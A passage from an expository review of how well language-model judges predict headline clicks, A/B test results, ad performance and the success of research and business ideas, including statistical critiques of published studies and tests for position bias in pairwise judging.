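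Few results are that clear. The average version got 54 clicks from 3,569 views, so two equally good headlines can easily differ by 20 clicks by chance. In an earlier draft of their study, Ye and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in only 28% of headline pairs.

As in the experiment on political messages, this noise limits how well any forecaster can score. If the true click rates of two headlines are 1.4% and 1.6%, the second wins a test of this size only about three quarters of the time.

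The archive's creators reported in 2024 that random assignment had not worked properly in tests from late June 2013 to early January 2014. The two most recent studies described below leave out those tests.

### Prompted models and models trained on clicks

Ye and colleagues gave models all the headlines from a test and asked which was the catchiest. They also trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on past tests to predict click rates. Jung and An, two researchers at the company Sigmine, repeated the comparison with newer models in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026). They trained on tests from before October 2014 and predicted the results of later ones.

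Accuracy depends heavily on the task. Picking the best headline in a test is hard because several may be nearly equal. Choosing between two headlines with significantly different click rates is much easier.

| Judge | Source | Picks the best headline in a test | Picks the better of a clearly different pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | Ye and colleagues | 38–40% | 57–65% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on clicks | Ye and colleagues | 47% | 83% |
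| Qwen3 8B, prompted | Jung and An | not reported | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, prompted | Jung and An | not reported | 72% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, trained on clicks | Jung and An | not reported | 83% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on clicks | Jung and An | 46% | 87% |

The pair results for GPT-4 and Llama come from the earlier draft by Ye and colleagues. Only the task changed between drafts, so the fall from 83% to 47% does not mean that the method got worse.

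Random guessing gets 50% of the pairs right. Ye and colleagues say it gets 33% of whole tests right, but half of their tests had four headlines and many had more. Based on the number of headlines they list per test, guessing would get about 25% right. If that is correct, the models beat chance by more than Ye and colleagues suggest.

People were as poor at picking the catchier headline as they were at picking persuasive political messages. Ye and colleagues showed survey respondents pairs of clearly different headlines and asked which was catchier. The 4,571 answers were about as accurate as random guesses.

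Training on clicks improved accuracy far more than using a larger model did. The 0.6-billion-parameter model that Jung and An trained beat every prompted model in their study, including Opus 5.5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached only 71% accuracy when shown the ten most similar pairs with the correct answers, while a simple statistical classifier using a numerical summary of each headline reached about 75%. In a test on 600 pairs, Opus 5.5 matched that classifier only when it reasoned at length and took the majority of five votes.

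Jung and An also looked at why the prompted models made mistakes. Headlines with a question mark tended to lose to versions without one, but the prompted Qwen model tended to prefer them. Opus 5.5 preferred headlines without a question mark, as readers did, but less than half as strongly. In one test, "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" had a click rate of 0.27%, compared with 1.20% for a version without a question. Both prompted models chose the headline with the question. Training on clicks corrected this error almost completely.

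### Combining a prediction with a live test

Ye and colleagues recommend using a model's predictions as a starting point for an experiment. Their method, LOLA, treats each prediction as if it came from visitors who had already seen the headline. If the model predicts a click rate p and the prediction counts as m imaginary views, then after n real views and c real clicks

estimated click rate = (c + pm) / (n + m)

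Suppose the model predicts a click rate of 2%, the prediction is given the same weight as 1,000 real views, and the true rate is 1%. After 1,000 real views with 10 clicks, the estimate is 1.5%. After 9,000 real views with 90 clicks, it is 1.1%, because the prediction has less influence as real views accumulate.

LOLA uses these estimates to decide which headline to show next, favouring headlines with high estimates or few views so far. It uses past tests to decide how many real views each prediction should count as. A second estimate, based only on real clicks, limits the damage when the model badly overrates a headline.

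Ye and colleagues simulated this on the Upworthy data. With little traffic, LOLA got 8–9% more clicks than running an ordinary A/B test and then showing the winner, and relying on the trained model alone did about as well as LOLA. With more traffic, LOLA beat both by 4–5%. Its lead over a standard adaptive test, which moves visitors towards the better headlines without any model, shrank from 6–7% with little traffic to 2–3% with more. LOLA therefore helps publishers most when their articles go stale before a full test can finish.

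### Correcting predictions with past clicks

A company might want to skip the live test and estimate the effect of a change from a model's predictions. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) of Spotify examined when that could work. They used 417 Upworthy tests in which one headline was a question and the other was not. Among real readers, the click rate was on average 0.116 percentage points lower for the questions.

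They then asked gpt-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, to predict how often a typical Facebook user of the period would click on each headline, and averaged ten answers per headline. The model correctly predicted that questions would do worse, but its predicted effect was 39% of the real one. In the survey experiments on persuasion, GPT-4 instead overestimated effects about twofold, so a correction learned in one setting may make predictions worse in another.

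Persson and colleagues tried to correct the predictions by calibrating them against click rates from past tests. Each of their three corrections estimated the click rate from the original prediction, headline length, calendar week and number of versions. They fitted each correction on four fifths of the tests and applied it to the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had covered every test. One correction was linear. The other two, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees, combine many decision trees and can fit more complicated patterns.

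| Source of the estimate | Effect of a question (percentage points) | Share of the real effect | Gap from the real effect, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real clicks | −0.116 | 100% | |
| Model, uncorrected | −0.045 | 39% | 2.7 |
| Model, linear correction | −0.056 | 48% | 2.3 |
| Model, random forest | −0.079 | 68% | 1.2 |
| Model, gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% | 1.4 |

A gap of more than about two standard errors is unlikely to be due to chance. By that test, the linear correction failed and the tree-based ones came within sampling error. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, a summary by the researchers, says that calibration "recovered the treatment effect", which is too generous. The best correction still missed about a third of the effect, and it came within sampling error because the uncertainty was large. Its 95% margin of error runs from a slight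 overestimate to missing about four fifths of the effect.

The linear correction also failed a check on later tests. Persson and colleagues fitted the corrections on the earliest 80% of the tests and compared the predicted click rates with the actual rates in the latest 20%. The linear correction missed the average click rate by 3.8 standard errors, and the tree-based ones missed it by about 1.5.

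Averaging several answers helped because it reduced the random variation that makes effects look smaller. With a linear correction, the share of the effect that remains follows the Spearman–Brown formula, which also applies to a panel of readers. If half the variation in single answers is noise, one answer preserves half the effect and the average of ten preserves 91%. Averaging cannot remove a consistent error, such as rating question headlines too high.

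### Why past tests cannot vouch for a new kind of advertisement

Persson and colleagues show that corrected predictions give the true effect under two conditions. The first, which they call surrogacy, is that the prediction captures everything about the change that affects people. Suppose two advertisements are similar except that one shows a familiar face. People prefer that one, but the model ignores the face and predicts a 1% click rate for both. Any correction based on the prediction will treat the two alike, so it cannot recover the difference.

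The second condition, comparability, is that predictions must relate to behaviour in the new test as they did in the old ones. If headlines with a predicted click rate of 1% got 1.5%, a new advertisement with the same predicted rate must also get 1.5%. A different audience, season or product could change this relationship even if the model interprets the advertisement perfectly.

Past tests can show that a condition has failed, but passing them is reassuring only about the kinds of change they included. For example, a retailer that has tested hundreds of text advertisements may want to launch its first video. To check surrogacy, it would need to know whether people respond to anything in the video that the prediction misses. To check comparability, it would need predictions and clicks for similar videos. Both checks require people to watch the video and respond, which is the live test the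 retailer hoped to avoid.

*Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (2026) notes that advertisements inside chatbot answers lack the large logs of past behaviour used to train other advertising models.

Upworthy is close to an ideal case for calibration, as Spotify acknowledges, because the versions are short, similar texts and the outcome is a click. Most companies have fewer tests, spread over different products and formats. Their corrections can also become outdated when a provider updates its model. The interface used to reach a model can affect its answers too. When Jung and An put the same questions to the same model through two interfaces, its answers matched only 64–79% of the time.

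A small pilot with real people can provide some of the missing evidence. Persson and colleagues suggest choosing its size by weighing the cost of each participant against the expected cost of launching the wrong version. A cheap, familiar change may need no pilot, while an expensive, unfamiliar one may need a pilot nearly as large as an ordinary A/B test.

### Simulated visitors

Some systems replace real visitors with simulated ones. *SimAB* (Rieder, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes one developed at Adobe. GPT-5-mini generates varied users, such as "Marketer Mia", and GPT-5 responds as each of them. Each simulated user is shown screenshots of two designs and chooses the one that better serves a goal, such as getting donations. The system adds users until the vote is statistically significant.

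Rieder and colleagues ran SimAB on 47 past tests of web pages and an application, all with a clear winner among real users. It picked a winner in 45 and was right in 30, or 67%. They compare this with 50% for guessing, but always picking the new design would have been right in 28 of the 45, or 62%. SimAB's lead of two tests could easily be luck, since the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, is only 0.27.

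The SimAB paper suggests using the system to discard weak designs before a live test, which one user called "killing bad ideas fast". The results give little support for this use. SimAB rejected the new design 14 times and was right eight times, so a team that acted on these rejections would have discarded six improvements while avoiding eight failures.

SimAB was more accurate on tests that it settled with fewer simulated users. It was right on 75% of the tests that took at most 70 users and on more than 80% of those that took at most 20. But that last group contains only about 14 tests, so the second figure is very uncertain.

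Statistical significance also means less in a simulation. Rieder and colleagues cite industry estimates that only 20–30% of real A/B tests reach it, while SimAB reached it in 95%. Simulated users cost little, so a system can keep adding them until even a slight preference in the model becomes significant, though people may be indifferent. Every past test in the study had a real winner, so the results can't show how often SimAB would pick a winner between two different designs that people like equally.

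Any system that predicts what people click or buy should have to beat simple rules as well as random guessing. *What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation* (2026) includes such rules in a test on a real Google Ads campaign for a jelly product. One rule assumes that a fixed share of viewers, such as 0.5%, will click.

### Images, video and sales

Prompted models have similar trouble with posts and videos. Jung and An describe an earlier test, PersuasionBench, in which models judged which of two tweets from the same brand had earned more likes. GPT-4o was right 60–62% of the time after seeing ten examples, while a 13-billion-parameter model trained on likes reached 76–81%.

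In their own test on short videos, Jung and An gave models the titles and information from the frames as text. On 200 new videos, their trained 8-billion-parameter model correctly predicted which got more likes per view 78% of the time, against 58% for a prompted Claude Sonnet. Neither model did much better than chance at predicting how long people would watch. The data on likes and watch time come from ordinary platform records, so they partly reflect which viewers each platform showed a video to.

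For news clicks, the prompted model, Sonnet, matched the trained model only when it was given the reader's past clicks. With that history, both picked the right article about 38% of the time, compared with 22% for guessing. A company with good records of individual customers may therefore gain less from training a model.

Models can also misdescribe an advertisement, even before they are used to predict its success. Gijs Overgoor, Samsun Knight and Yakov Bart asked models yes-or-no questions about the content of video advertisements, according to SMU's *Are AI Models Smart Enough Yet to Measure Ad Performance?*. VideoLLaMA 2, an open model, showed a strong "yes bias", meaning it tended to answer yes whatever the video contained. Google's Gemini Flash did better but still answered yes too often. Overgoor and colleagues then trained a model on answers from human coders, and it became more accurate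 than the individual coders.

A yes-bias can hide what makes advertisements work. Suppose 20% of advertisements urge people to buy now, and these sell 10% more than the rest. A model correctly flags 95% of them but also flags half of the others, so only about a third of the advertisements it flags urge people to buy now. Comparing sales by its labels would show a difference of about 3%, and the advertiser might wrongly conclude that such appeals have little effect on sales.

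Even with accurate labels, developers must choose which outcome a judge should predict. Overgoor and colleagues studied data on 2,000 television advertisements and found that people reacted badly to calls to buy or visit a shop, and well to product details and attractive images. Overgoor says the disliked appeals still get people to the shop. An advertiser who trained a judge on viewers' ratings could end up with likeable advertisements that sell less.

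Vendors' accuracy figures need the same scrutiny. The advertising group WPP claims in *Creativity evaluation pod* that its system scores campaign ideas to within as little as 0.7 points of its experts on a 12-point scale. It does not report how much the experts' scores vary. If most of them fall within a point of the average, a system that gave every idea the average score could also be off by about 0.7 points. WPP says it based the scale on real campaign performance, but it reports no test of the system's scores against clicks or sales. The example scores for two of its other scales came from Gemini's ratings of 22 Reddit stories.

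### Screening before a live test

The most defensible use of a model's predictions is to remove some weak versions before a live test, as Spotify also suggests. A large experiment at Meta shows why this step should remove only a few. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026), a small model trained on an advertiser's past A/B tests helped to select 40 AI-written versions of a promotional email. The researchers sent these and 10 human-written versions to 5.1 million recipients and recorded how many opened each one.

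The model's top-ranked version finished 43rd of 50. Six AI-written versions beat the best human-written one. None of the six were in the model's top 10, but five were in its top 30. Lee and colleagues present this as evidence that the model is good at building a shortlist, but a random 30 would include at least five of the six about 22% of the time.

The model did slightly better in a broader comparison. Of the 30 versions it ranked highest, 53% beat the average human-written one, compared with 30% of the 20 it ranked lowest. The model had already helped choose the AI-written versions, which probably removed the weakest and left versions that were hard to tell apart. The model may be more useful for judging unfiltered drafts.

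Screening has a limited benefit. Removing 20 of 50 versions gives each remaining version 67% more visitors and shrinks its margin of error by about 23%, but the advertiser may discard the best version before it is tested. The final choice should always come from the live test. Lee and colleagues recorded only whether people opened the email, so an advertiser whose goal is sales should measure purchases in the live test where possible.

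Adding a few randomly chosen versions that the model rejected to every live test, as a campaign should with low-ranked messages, also shows whether the screening works. If the rejects beat the current advertisement as often as the versions the model kept, the screening adds nothing. One test will contain too few rejects to settle this, so it makes sense to pool the results of several tests.

The same data can reveal other reasons to stop screening until there are new results to recalibrate with. The model may consistently favour a feature that real visitors avoid, as Qwen did with question marks, or its corrected predictions may start to miss the average click rate in recent tests. A model update or a move to a new format is also a reason to stop and recalibrate, even if every earlier check went well.

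## Ideas: do scores predict which ones turn out well

A website's editors can see within days which headline people clicked, but a company may wait years to find out whether a product idea was good. Until then it has to rely on opinions, which a language model can provide cheaply. *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (2025) covers 61 studies of people developing ideas with language models. Of the 46 studies that assessed the ideas, 12 used both people and models to do so, and 9 used models alone.

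Researchers can compare a model's scores with experts' opinions of the ideas, with ratings of originality, or with the results when someone carries out the ideas. A model can do well on one comparison and badly on another, partly because experts' opinions predict those results only weakly.

### Agreement with experts

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, used GPT-5.5 to compare research directions that several AI systems had proposed. To check its judgments, they recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise to each compare one pair of research reports, with five people assigned to each of ten pairs. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. It agreed with the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs.

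An automated system had refined each idea, run small experiments and written up the results in the reports, so everyone could see some evidence of how the idea worked. The sample was also only ten pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for the judge's agreement runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%.

Even if the judge's lead is real, the judge may only be applying the experts' shared taste more consistently than they do. If each expert picks the general favourite in a pair 70% of the time, two experts will agree on 58% of pairs, which is the rate in the study. A judge that always picks the favourite would agree with each expert on 70%.

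Experts' shared taste may be mistaken, so a judge that matches it may still be wrong. If 70% of experts prefer the more ambitious idea in every pair, but that idea works better in only 40% of pairs, a judge that always picks it will agree with 70% of the experts and be wrong about 60% of the pairs.

### Originality of research ideas

Judges have done much worse at assessing whether research ideas are original. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) had models read the background papers behind a published study and propose research questions. Two experts then decided whether GPT-5.5's best question or the study's own question was less obvious. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro made the same comparison.

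Across 50 comparisons, one expert favoured the authors' question 78% of the time and the other 56%. Gemini favoured GPT-5.5's question 82% of the time and DeepSeek 52%. The experts agreed with each other on 60% of comparisons, but the model judges agreed with the experts on only 22% to 40%.

Ties counted as a third verdict. Given how often each rater used each of the three verdicts, chance would produce about 49% agreement between the two experts and 19% to 36% between a judge and an expert. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore about 0.2 for the two experts, which is weak agreement, and no more than 0.06 for any judge and expert, which is almost none.

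The judges' preference for GPT-5.5 is less certain than it looks, because GPT-5.5 had five attempts and only the question the judge scored highest counted. A judge that ranked all six questions at random would put at least one of GPT-5.5's five above the authors' question 83% of the time.

In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) tested judges against a larger group of experts. They collected 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2022 and 2023, keeping only papers whose reviewers roughly agreed about novelty. They converted the reviewers' scores to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly innovative). Seven models scored 277 of the ideas, using a summary of each idea and the abstracts of related papers.

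GPT-5 did best, with an average error of 0.93 points, but giving every idea a 3 would have produced a smaller error, 0.86. None of the models identified any of the 15 ideas that reviewers considered not novel. Yet GPT-5's explanations contained nearly 90% of the reviewers' arguments about what was already known and a similar share of their arguments about what was new, so it evidently found the right considerations but weighed them badly.

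Another approach is to check whether other researchers later pursued similar ideas. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B generate 200 research ideas and matched them to papers published over the following 30 months. An idea scored well if it resembled a paper that was widely cited or had appeared at a leading conference. For the 100 ideas generated with access to earlier papers, novelty scores from Qwen3-32B correlated at −0.29 with this outcome. For the other 100, there was no clear relationship.

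Jiang concludes that models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. But the outcome measure penalises originality, because an idea scores zero unless someone publishes something similar. An idea that is ten years early would score the same as a worthless one.

### Short creativity tests

Models are much better at scoring short creativity tests. In the Alternate Uses Task, people list as many uses as they can for an object such as a brick, and raters score the originality of the answers. *S-DAT* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.66 between two human judges on this task. OCSAI, a scoring system trained on human ratings, reached a correlation of 0.81 with human raters, according to *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026).

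A correlation of 0.81 is close to the highest we could expect. If two raters correlate at 0.66, their average has a reliability of about 0.80 by the Spearman–Brown formula. A perfect judge would correlate with that average at about 0.89 (√0.80). This comparison is rough because the human and OCSAI figures come from different collections of answers.

Off-the-shelf judges can come close to this if they are given rated examples. In *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* (2025), GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rated the originality of short solutions to science and engineering problems. Their scores correlated with human ratings at 0.60 and 0.67. When the prompt included solutions that people had already rated, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.76. Rated examples did not consistently help with Persian literary texts, perhaps because a few examples convey the standard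 for a brief answer better than the standard for a literary style.

Answers to this kind of task are easier to judge than research or business ideas. They are short, and many people answer the same question, so a scorer can learn that using a brick as a doorstop is common, whereas judging the novelty of a research idea can require knowing what a whole field has published. An answer's quality also depends only on what raters think of it, because nobody has to make the idea work.

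### When people carry out the ideas

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how experts' ratings of ideas change once the ideas have become finished projects. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from topics the researcher had chosen. All the ideas were new ways of prompting language models. Experts had written 19, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. The recruited researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about the results.

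In an earlier study, reviewers scored the ideas on paper. In the later study, 58 reviewers scored the finished projects. Reviewers in both studies didn't know whether each idea came from a person or a model.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
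| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on every measure, but their scores then fell significantly more on all of them. They ended up behind, though with only 43 projects that final difference could be due to chance. This is strong evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead, but only weak evidence that they were worse than the human ideas.

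The reviewers' comments help explain the change. When reviewers had only the idea to read, they often assumed that the method would work or said that their opinion depended on the experiments. Once they saw the results, they could tell that some methods barely improved on simpler ones. They also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which they had almost entirely overlooked before.

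Changes made to the ideas while carrying them out explain little of the fall in scores. Six of the AI ideas included studies with human raters, which Si and colleagues replaced with automatic evaluation to save time and money. When they left those six out, the scores of AI ideas still fell significantly more than those of human ideas.

The scores ideas got on paper mostly correlated only weakly with the scores for the finished work. People gave these scores, but a model that reproduced them perfectly would have made the same mistakes. The gap between the two scores may differ in other fields, because prompting methods are unusually easy to make sound good and quick to test.

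### Predicting which research idea will work better

A model can also predict results directly, rather than what reviewers will say. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of methods from AI papers and asked which method in each pair had performed better on most of the paper's tests. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers for relevant evidence.

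*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained a much smaller model, Qwen3 8B, on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards.

| Study and test | Pairs | Off-the-shelf model | Trained model | Expert majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, full test | 1,585 | 52% (GPT-4.1) | 77% | not tested |
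| Wen and colleagues, comparison with experts | 45 | not reported | 64% | 49% |
| Wen and colleagues, unpublished results | 33 | not reported | 64% | not tested |
| Mule and colleagues, language research | 869 | 61% (GPT-5) | 77% | not tested |
| Mule and colleagues, newer papers in other fields | 705 | 46% (GPT-5) | 46% | not tested |

The accuracy figures for models follow an unusually strict rule, under which a model had to judge each pair correctly in both orders. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that always chose the first idea would score zero. Wen and colleagues describe off-the-shelf models as no better than random guessing, but GPT-4.1's score of 52% may reflect some skill. If it chose a different idea in each order for all the pairs it did not get right, giving half credit for those pairs would raise its accuracy to 76%.

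Five researchers familiar with the topic judged each pair once, so guessing would have given them 50%. They spent about nine minutes on each pair, and their majority was right on 22 of 45. The trained model was right on 29. The seven-pair lead could still be luck, though the strict rule put the model at a disadvantage.

Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time. Five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time, because each person's own result counts towards it. These experts had little consensus for a judge to learn, and following it would not have helped to predict the results.

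As with fiction, training on a weak judge's explanations lowered accuracy. GPT-4.1 reached 77% when trained on outcomes alone and 48% when also trained on its own explanations.

Mule and colleagues' results suggest that some of what a trained model learns applies only to familiar material. Their main test used the same leaderboards and years as the training data. On newer papers from other fields, the model that had scored 77% fell to 46%, and their best trained model reached only 49%. That test also included pairs that differed very little in performance, which are harder to predict. Some of the learning did carry over to another collection, since Mule and colleagues' best model scored 67% on the test set from Wen and colleagues.

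### Business and product ideas

Most comparisons of business ideas use experts' opinions, which vary widely. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, gathered about 3,000 expert scores for 300 product ideas based on patents. The scores covered six qualities, including technical validity, competitive advantage and market size. The experts disagreed substantially about exact scores but agreed more about which ideas to select.

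Hirota and colleagues suggest that these disagreements reflect consistent differences between experts, and that a judge could learn to imitate a particular evaluator. A company could use such judges to predict where its engineers and sales staff would disagree, but not to determine which department is right.

The best evidence on whether models can predict results comes from a forecasting contest on Kickstarter, a website where people fund new products. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, chose 30 American technology projects that were still raising money. They gave people and models the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words, without the amounts raised so far. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, and its ranking ordered the projects by number of wins. The researchers published the forecasts before the results were known.

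| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best of three investors | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst of three investors | 0.04 | 52% |

Several GPT-5 models also did well, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.71. Gemini's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be luck, but its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063). The three investors were students or recent graduates of a business school, though they had professional experience in fields such as venture capital and consulting. Claude models did worse than most of the others, so a model's general ability was again an unreliable guide to how well it judges.

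The contest measured how much money each project raised, not whether it became a successful company. An expensive gadget may raise more than a cheap one with more buyers, and either may fail before it ships. The result supports using models to predict demand for a product from its description, but it is little evidence that they can predict whether the team can deliver it.

In an earlier study of startup pitches by Csaszar and colleagues, model scores correlated at 0.52 with venture capitalists' assessments. They point out that such agreement may come from shared biases. Developers of idea generators sometimes have even less evidence. *MBA* (2026) describes a system trained with rewards for creative and feasible business ideas, but leaves direct human evaluation of the ideas to future work.

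### Testing a judge on past ideas

The quickest way to test a judge is to have it score old ideas whose results are known. The main danger is that the model may have read those results during training. If it remembers the results for a share m of the ideas and predicts the rest with accuracy a, then

measured accuracy = m + (1 − m)a

A model that has memorized 30% of the results and picks at random on the rest will score 65% when choosing between two ideas, but only 50% when the ideas are new.

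The safest public examples are ideas whose results appeared after the model's training data ended. Wen and colleagues required at least one idea in each test pair to be newer than GPT-4.1's training data, and limited the model's searches to papers from before the same cutoff. In Jiang's study, the ideas were supposed to anticipate papers published after June 2023, but the model that generated them had training data up to December 2023. Jiang calls those six months a safety margin, but the overlap means the training data could have included some of those papers.

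Descriptions can also reveal what happened later. *From Ideas to Actions* (2026) tries to predict a startup's success as if it had just been founded, but the descriptions of past companies can include their current taglines and website text. A company that found customers may now describe a different product from the one it first proposed. A fair test uses the original proposal with names removed. Testers can also ask the model to identify each project and say what became of it, then exclude any it recognises, though the model may still remember a project it fails to name.

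A judge trained only on old material is less likely to have seen how the ideas turned out. Artiles and colleagues trained small models from scratch on papers published before 2025 and had them rank 1.1 million combinations of research concepts. The top 10,000 included 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared in papers from 2025, compared with about 21 expected by chance. But only 29 of the 762 joined concepts that had never appeared together in an earlier paper, where chance would give about 12. The models were much better at predicting which familiar combinations researchers would return to than which new ones they would try.

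Private records avoid most of this problem, because a company's unpublished results are unlikely to be in any training data. Wen and colleagues tested their trained model on 33 comparisons from unpublished projects. It was right on 21, but guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Among 30 ideas, even a rank correlation of 0.3 could be due to chance. A company with few records can therefore detect an excellent judge but may not be able to tell a mediocre one from a useless one.

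An archive also contains results only for ideas that someone approved. If managers rejected every unusual proposal, no one can tell from their records whether a judge would be right to reject them too. As with advertisements, trying out a few low-scoring ideas would provide some of the missing results.

A company can save the judge's scores for new ideas before work begins and compare them with the results later. Early milestones, such as whether a prototype works, can shorten the wait if they predicted final success in past projects. The company will probably be using a different model by the time the results arrive, so it should save the original proposals and keep the results private. It can then test each new model on the same ideas.

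## Testing for effects of order, length, labels and ornate style

A tester can find some of a judge's faults in an afternoon, without human ratings and without waiting, perhaps for years, to learn whether the judge was right about an idea. The tester changes one thing that should not matter, such as the order of the pieces or the author's name on one of them, and runs the judge again. If the verdict changes, at least one of the two verdicts was wrong.

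### Position bias and the swap test

The simplest of these checks is the swap test, which runs every pair in both orders. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of stories, each with one story by writer A and one by writer B. A wins 70% of the pairs when A's story comes first and 40% when it comes second. Then

balanced rate = (70 + 40) / 2 = 55%

gain from the first slot = (70 − 40) / 2 = 15 points

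A tester who always put A first would report that A won comfortably, while one who always put A second would report that A lost.

Order matters most when two pieces are close in quality. The Bradley–Terry method, which converts a gap in quality into a chance of winning, helps to explain why. If the first slot is worth one extra point of quality, each of two equally good stories wins 73% of the time from the first slot and 27% from the second, a difference of 46 percentage points. A story that is three points better than its rival wins 98% of the time from the first slot and 88% from the second, a difference of 10 percentage points.

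Model judges are more likely to change their verdict when the order of two texts is swapped if the texts are close in quality. Shi and colleagues reported this pattern in 2025, and Brocai and Becker found it again in *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), using six small models to judge school texts and student essays that people had already rated. After the order was swapped, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict 66% of the time on the quarter of school-text pairs closest in quality and 96% of the time on the quarter furthest apart.

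Brocai and Becker argue that a judge's overall flip rate is a poor guide to how well it ranks texts. Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict on only 22% of the school-text pairs, yet its final ranking correlated with the human one at 0.68, about the same as GPT-5.4-nano, which kept 78%. Consistency on very unequal pairs predicted ranking accuracy well (a correlation of 0.90), while consistency on close pairs hardly did (0.25). These figures are rough because they come from only 12 combinations of judge and text collection. They suggest that an editor can tolerate flips between similar stories when sorting a large pile, but not when choosing between two finalists.

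The same model's order bias can change direction with the task or the layout of the prompt. When GPT-5.4-mini contradicted itself, it chose the first text 97% of the time on the school texts but only 3% of the time on the student essays. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that judges comparing summaries of news articles mostly favoured whichever summary was next to the article, so moving the article from the top of the prompt to the bottom could reverse the bias. A correction measured with one prompt may therefore worsen the results of another.

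Models also differ greatly in how strongly they favor one slot. When *BayesJudge* (2026) tested models on news summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot in both orders 794 times and the first slot in both orders once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the second slot in both orders 68 times and the first slot in both orders 38 times.

Persuasive writing gives some of the most extreme results. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) gave small or older models two replies to the same ChangeMyView post, one of which had changed the poster's mind, and asked them to pick the more persuasive one. The middle columns of the table show the arithmetic above applied to their results.

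| Judge | Right when the successful reply came first | Right when it came second | Balanced accuracy | Gain from the second slot | Accuracy when scoring replies separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 82% | 56% | 25 points | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 31% | 85% | 58% | 27 points | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38% | 78% | 58% | 20 points | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35% | 84% | 60% | 24 points | 56% |

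Labruna and colleagues concluded that pairwise comparison was too unreliable, so they had the models score each reply separately. But for three of the four models, simple separate scoring was less accurate than pairwise comparison averaged over both orders, and for the fourth, Llama, the two methods were about equally accurate. Even a large position bias is therefore not a sufficient reason to give up on pairwise comparison.

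### What averaging over both orders repairs

Averaging over both orders of every pair stops the first slot's advantage from favoring either story, but it doesn't recover the information lost to the bias. Suppose the first slot is worth three points and one story is one point better than the other. The better story wins 98% of the time when it appears first and 12% when it appears second, for an average of 55%. An unbiased judge would choose it 73% of the time, so the average greatly understates its lead.

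Averaging also hides how often the judge contradicts itself. In the example with writers A and B, the judge must have picked the first slot in both orders on at least 30 of the 100 pairs. But A would also win 70% when first and 40% when second if the judge picked the first slot both times on 60 pairs, the second slot both times on 30 and A both times on the other 10, which would mean it contradicted itself on 90 pairs. A tester should therefore record the flip rate as well as the balanced rate and the slot's gain.

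Many models change their verdicts when they are given the same prompt again, so some flips are not caused by order. Suttle and Lillis allowed for this in their legal experiment by measuring how often models changed their decision on a case without any arguments. Reversing the order of the parties usually changed far more decisions. A simpler baseline is to run the original order twice.

Judges contradict themselves less often when they can declare a tie. When Zarei and colleagues forced a choice between two summaries, their four judges changed their answer after the order was swapped on between 24% and 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout. Allowing the answer "equal" and having the judge assess the summaries criterion by criterion cut these disagreements by 44–65%. Part of that improvement comes from pairs that the judge now calls equal in both orders, which count as agreement.

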